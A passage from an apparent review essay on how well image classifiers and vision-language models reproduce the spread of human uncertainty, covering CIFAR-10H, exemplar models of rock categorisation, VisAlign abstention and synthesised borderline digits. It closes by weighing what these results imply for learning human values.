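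The second row is the control, because those networks were trained on the same extra photographs without the spread of people's answers. Relative to this control, the category averages produced 60% to 74% of the total improvement. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning that people often confuse cats with dogs, or from becoming less confident. The rest required information about how people saw each individual photograph.

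Networks trained from the start on the spread of people's answers were also about 5% better at predicting the second most common answer than networks trained on single labels, a result that doesn't depend on confidence.

Accuracy poorly predicted how well a network matched human uncertainty. Shake-Shake, the state-of-the-art network of the eight, was not one of the three best matches before the further training. A network can get the top answer right and still be overconfident, underconfident or unsure between the wrong categories.

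Training on the spreads also helped somewhat with unfamiliar images. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder set in which, for example, gazelles counted as deer. After a simple adversarial attack, five of the eight networks were more accurate than their controls, but a stronger attack reduced accuracy to about 1%, compared with 0% for the controls.

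### Using a network's features in a model of human decisions

Further training changes both a network's activations and its readout, whereas Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models*, replaced only the readout. They used the activations as coordinates in exemplar models and in prototype models, which compare an item with the average member of each category. They fitted these models to the CIFAR-10H answers and tested them on held-out images.

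The choice of coordinates mattered far more than whether the model used exemplars or prototypes. Activations from AlexNet and DenseNet, which were trained on labeled photographs, predicted people's answers well, while raw pixels, hand-designed features and activations from an unsupervised image generator predicted them poorly.

DenseNet's probabilities did about as well as the psychological models on photographs that people agreed about, but the psychological models did better on photographs that divided people. General overconfidence in the network can't explain this difference, because the researchers had already adjusted the sharpness of its probabilities to fit the human answers. The network's activations evidently contained information about people's uncertainty that its own readout did not use in the way the psychological models did.

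The successful models could weight each dimension separately. According to an earlier preprint of the study, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a basic prototype model without such weights did worse than the networks' own probabilities. However, fitting the weights may have created some of the resemblance to people, as Avitan and Golan showed a flexible fit can do for similarity judgments. The results therefore show that the activations can support human-like uncertainty, but not that the networks are uncertain about the same images as people.

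### Human-like dimensions and choices about rocks

A more direct test of the exemplar model uses photographs of rocks, which most people have to learn to classify. For *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had vision-language models rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 photographs. They used the ratings to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space. For CLIP and ResNet-50, they built the same kind of space from distances between activations. They compared each space with one derived from people's ratings. The dimensions of that human space include lightness, grain size and shininess.

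Finally, they used each space in an exemplar model to predict the share of people who had sorted each of 120 rocks into each of ten categories. The basic version had only three adjustable numbers: a constant for how decisive people are, a rate of random guessing, and the constant c. An extended version added attention weights and five more dimensions rated by people.

| Source of the space | Average correlation with human dimensions | Variance explained, basic version | Variance explained, extended version |
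|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | – | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.76 | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

Qwen's dimensions were the most human-like on average, but its space predicted people's choices much worse than GPT-4o's did. The attention-weight example suggests this is because the comparison of dimensions ignored how much each one contributed to the distances, which matters in the basic exemplar model. The comparison ignored this because it allowed the researchers to stretch or shrink each dimension. In the extended version, Qwen's disadvantage shrank from 13.8 percentage points to 3.4, although the five extra dimensions may explain part of the improvement.

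Qwen had the higher average because it matched people far better than GPT-4o on red versus green hue (0.75 against 0.32). GPT-4o matched them better on six of the other seven dimensions. If hue matters little for sorting these rocks, Qwen's higher average wouldn't help much.

Surprisingly, GPT-4o's ratings predicted people's choices better than people's own ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings are a less noisy version of human perception. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human space was probably imprecise. For GPT-4o, the researchers also averaged up to 20 possible ratings per pair, weighted by their probability, whereas the other vision-language models gave one whole number.

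The researchers combined GPT-4o's similarity ratings with a theory of human decisions, which they fitted to human answers. They did not ask GPT-4o to classify the rocks, so its own classifications could still have a different spread.

### When the right answer may be not to answer

*VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) let people and models abstain, whereas the tests above required an answer for every image. The data set has ten categories (humans and nine kinds of animal) and 900 test images in three groups. Models should classify the 300 clear photographs and abstain on 400 others, which show unrelated objects, similar species, drawings and sculptures, or hybrids such as a zebra's body with an elephant's head. The remaining 200 are cropped or corrupted to varying degrees, and the researchers collected answers from 134 people for each one.

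The study scored models by the Hellinger distance between their probabilities and the distribution of people's responses, so lower scores are better. A model that gave equal probability to all 11 options would score 0.76 on an image that 60% of people called a tiger and 40% declined to classify. On the 200 uncertain images, average distances ranged from 0.54 to 0.77 for models trained only on the study's own photographs. The best models pretrained on ImageNet reached 0.26, but other pretrained models did no better than those without pretraining.

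A good match on uncertain images did not ensure sensible answers elsewhere. The table shows the results for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The researchers made it more likely to abstain when it spread its probability more evenly across the ten categories.

| Images | Distance from the human answer |
|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 0.06 |
| Unrelated objects | 0.21 |
| Cropped or corrupted photographs | 0.26 |
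| Similar species, such as a donkey | 0.44 |
| Drawings and sculptures | 0.65 |
| Hybrids | 0.76 |

The two worst results, for drawings and hybrids, are harder to interpret than the others. The researchers decided in advance that people would abstain on these images, and collected the spread of human answers only for the cropped and corrupted photographs. But some people would probably call a drawing of an elephant an elephant, and hybrids are clear borderline cases, so a single correct answer is least justified for these images.

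The uncertain images were often fairly clear to people. Fleiss' kappa for agreement between people was 0.80, and people usually gave the same answer when an image appeared twice (0.91).

### Making images that divide people

Researchers can also create borderline images deliberately. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits at the perceptual boundaries of neural networks. Some images made one network split its probability between two digits, such as 3 and 7, and others made two networks confidently disagree. The second method resembles the one used to make controversial stimuli, but Wei and colleagues used an image generator trained on real digits to keep the images recognizable.

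After exclusions, the data contained 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were either of the two intended digits, though often nearly everyone chose the same digit. People disagreed on over half of the images. This overstates how many were ambiguous, because each image received only about six answers and one careless answer would count as disagreement.

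The researchers then trained the networks further on the human answers. This raised the networks' accuracy in predicting people's responses by about 20 percentage points without noticeably reducing their average accuracy on ordinary digits. For one network, VGG, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's rose from 0.08 to 0.74.

The starting value of 0.08 is low partly because of the method. If researchers design images so that a network gives two answers nearly equal probability, its uncertainty will vary little from image to image and can't closely track people's. The 0.08 is therefore not a good estimate for borderline images in general. The value after training is more informative because it shows that a network can learn which of these images people disagree on.

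Some of the disagreement came from lasting differences between individuals. Training a separate network on each person's answers raised accuracy by about 5 more points, with improvements for 241 of the 246 people. In another experiment with 18 people, the researchers used these personal networks to design images that two particular people should see differently. The share of images on which the two gave different intended answers rose by only about 3 points. But when they differed, each person gave the answer predicted for them about 12 points more often than with the earlier images.

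*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability on Facial Expressions* (2025) applies the method to emotions, using 22,450 answers from 66 people about 1,678 generated faces. A generated face doesn't belong to a real person whose feelings could be checked, so human answers are the only available standard. In that respect, judging its emotion resembles making a moral judgment more than identifying what is in a blurry photograph does.

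### From photographs to values

People can describe an act in the same terms and still disagree about whether it was wrong. Suppose you tell a friend that you love a gift you dislike. Using the distances from the attention-weight example, suppose this remark differs from an acceptable kindness only in truthfulness, by 1, and from a harmful lie only in intention, by 1.2. Someone who gives truthfulness and intention equal weight will probably find the remark acceptable, while someone who puts 60% of the weight on truthfulness will lean slightly toward finding it wrong.

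Human-like representations can still help a system learn such judgments. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) collected people's judgments of written descriptions of actions on ten aspects of value, including ethics, honesty and fairness. They also collected similarity judgments from people and several language models. They then trained AI agents that repeatedly chose an action and were rewarded based on the human judgment of it. Agents whose representations agreed more with people's learned more safely and generalized better to new actions.

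The rewards correspond to the labeled examples in the exemplar model. A human-like sense of similarity helps an agent extend people's judgments to similar actions, but the agent still needs those judgments. The result is therefore evidence that human-like similarity helps an agent learn people's values, but not that a model with human-like similarity already shares those values or would classify borderline actions as people do.

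Rewording a scenario can test whether a model responds to the right differences. "She told him the truth to help him" and "She told him the truth to hurt him" differ by one word, but many people would judge them differently. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) used moral scenarios with small changes in wording that greatly changed the meaning, and found that the models' responses differed notably from people's. A model can agree with people on familiar scenarios partly because it has learned which answers go with which wording. Such studies also need people's answers to the reworded versions, since the original answers no longer apply.

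The reasoning from the image studies applies to values better than the quantitative results do. The exemplar model isn't specific to images, and a single correct label hides disagreement about a moral question just as it does about a photograph. But much of the uncertainty in CIFAR-10H and VisAlign arises because the images lack detail, and a sharper photograph would often resolve it, whereas people who disagree about a white lie may already know all the relevant facts. A network's success at predicting which blurry animal images people disagree about is therefore weak evidence that a language model can do the same for moral questions.

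It is also less clear whose answers a model should match. Almost any large group of people can provide a reasonable standard for photographs of cats and trucks, but the spread of answers to a moral question may differ between cultures, professions or generations. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their images can't fully capture cultural influences on perception, and the problem is probably greater for values. Even a model that matched the right group's spread would only predict how that group would answer. If 60% of people consider an action acceptable and 40% don't, those figures alone don't determine what a model should do.
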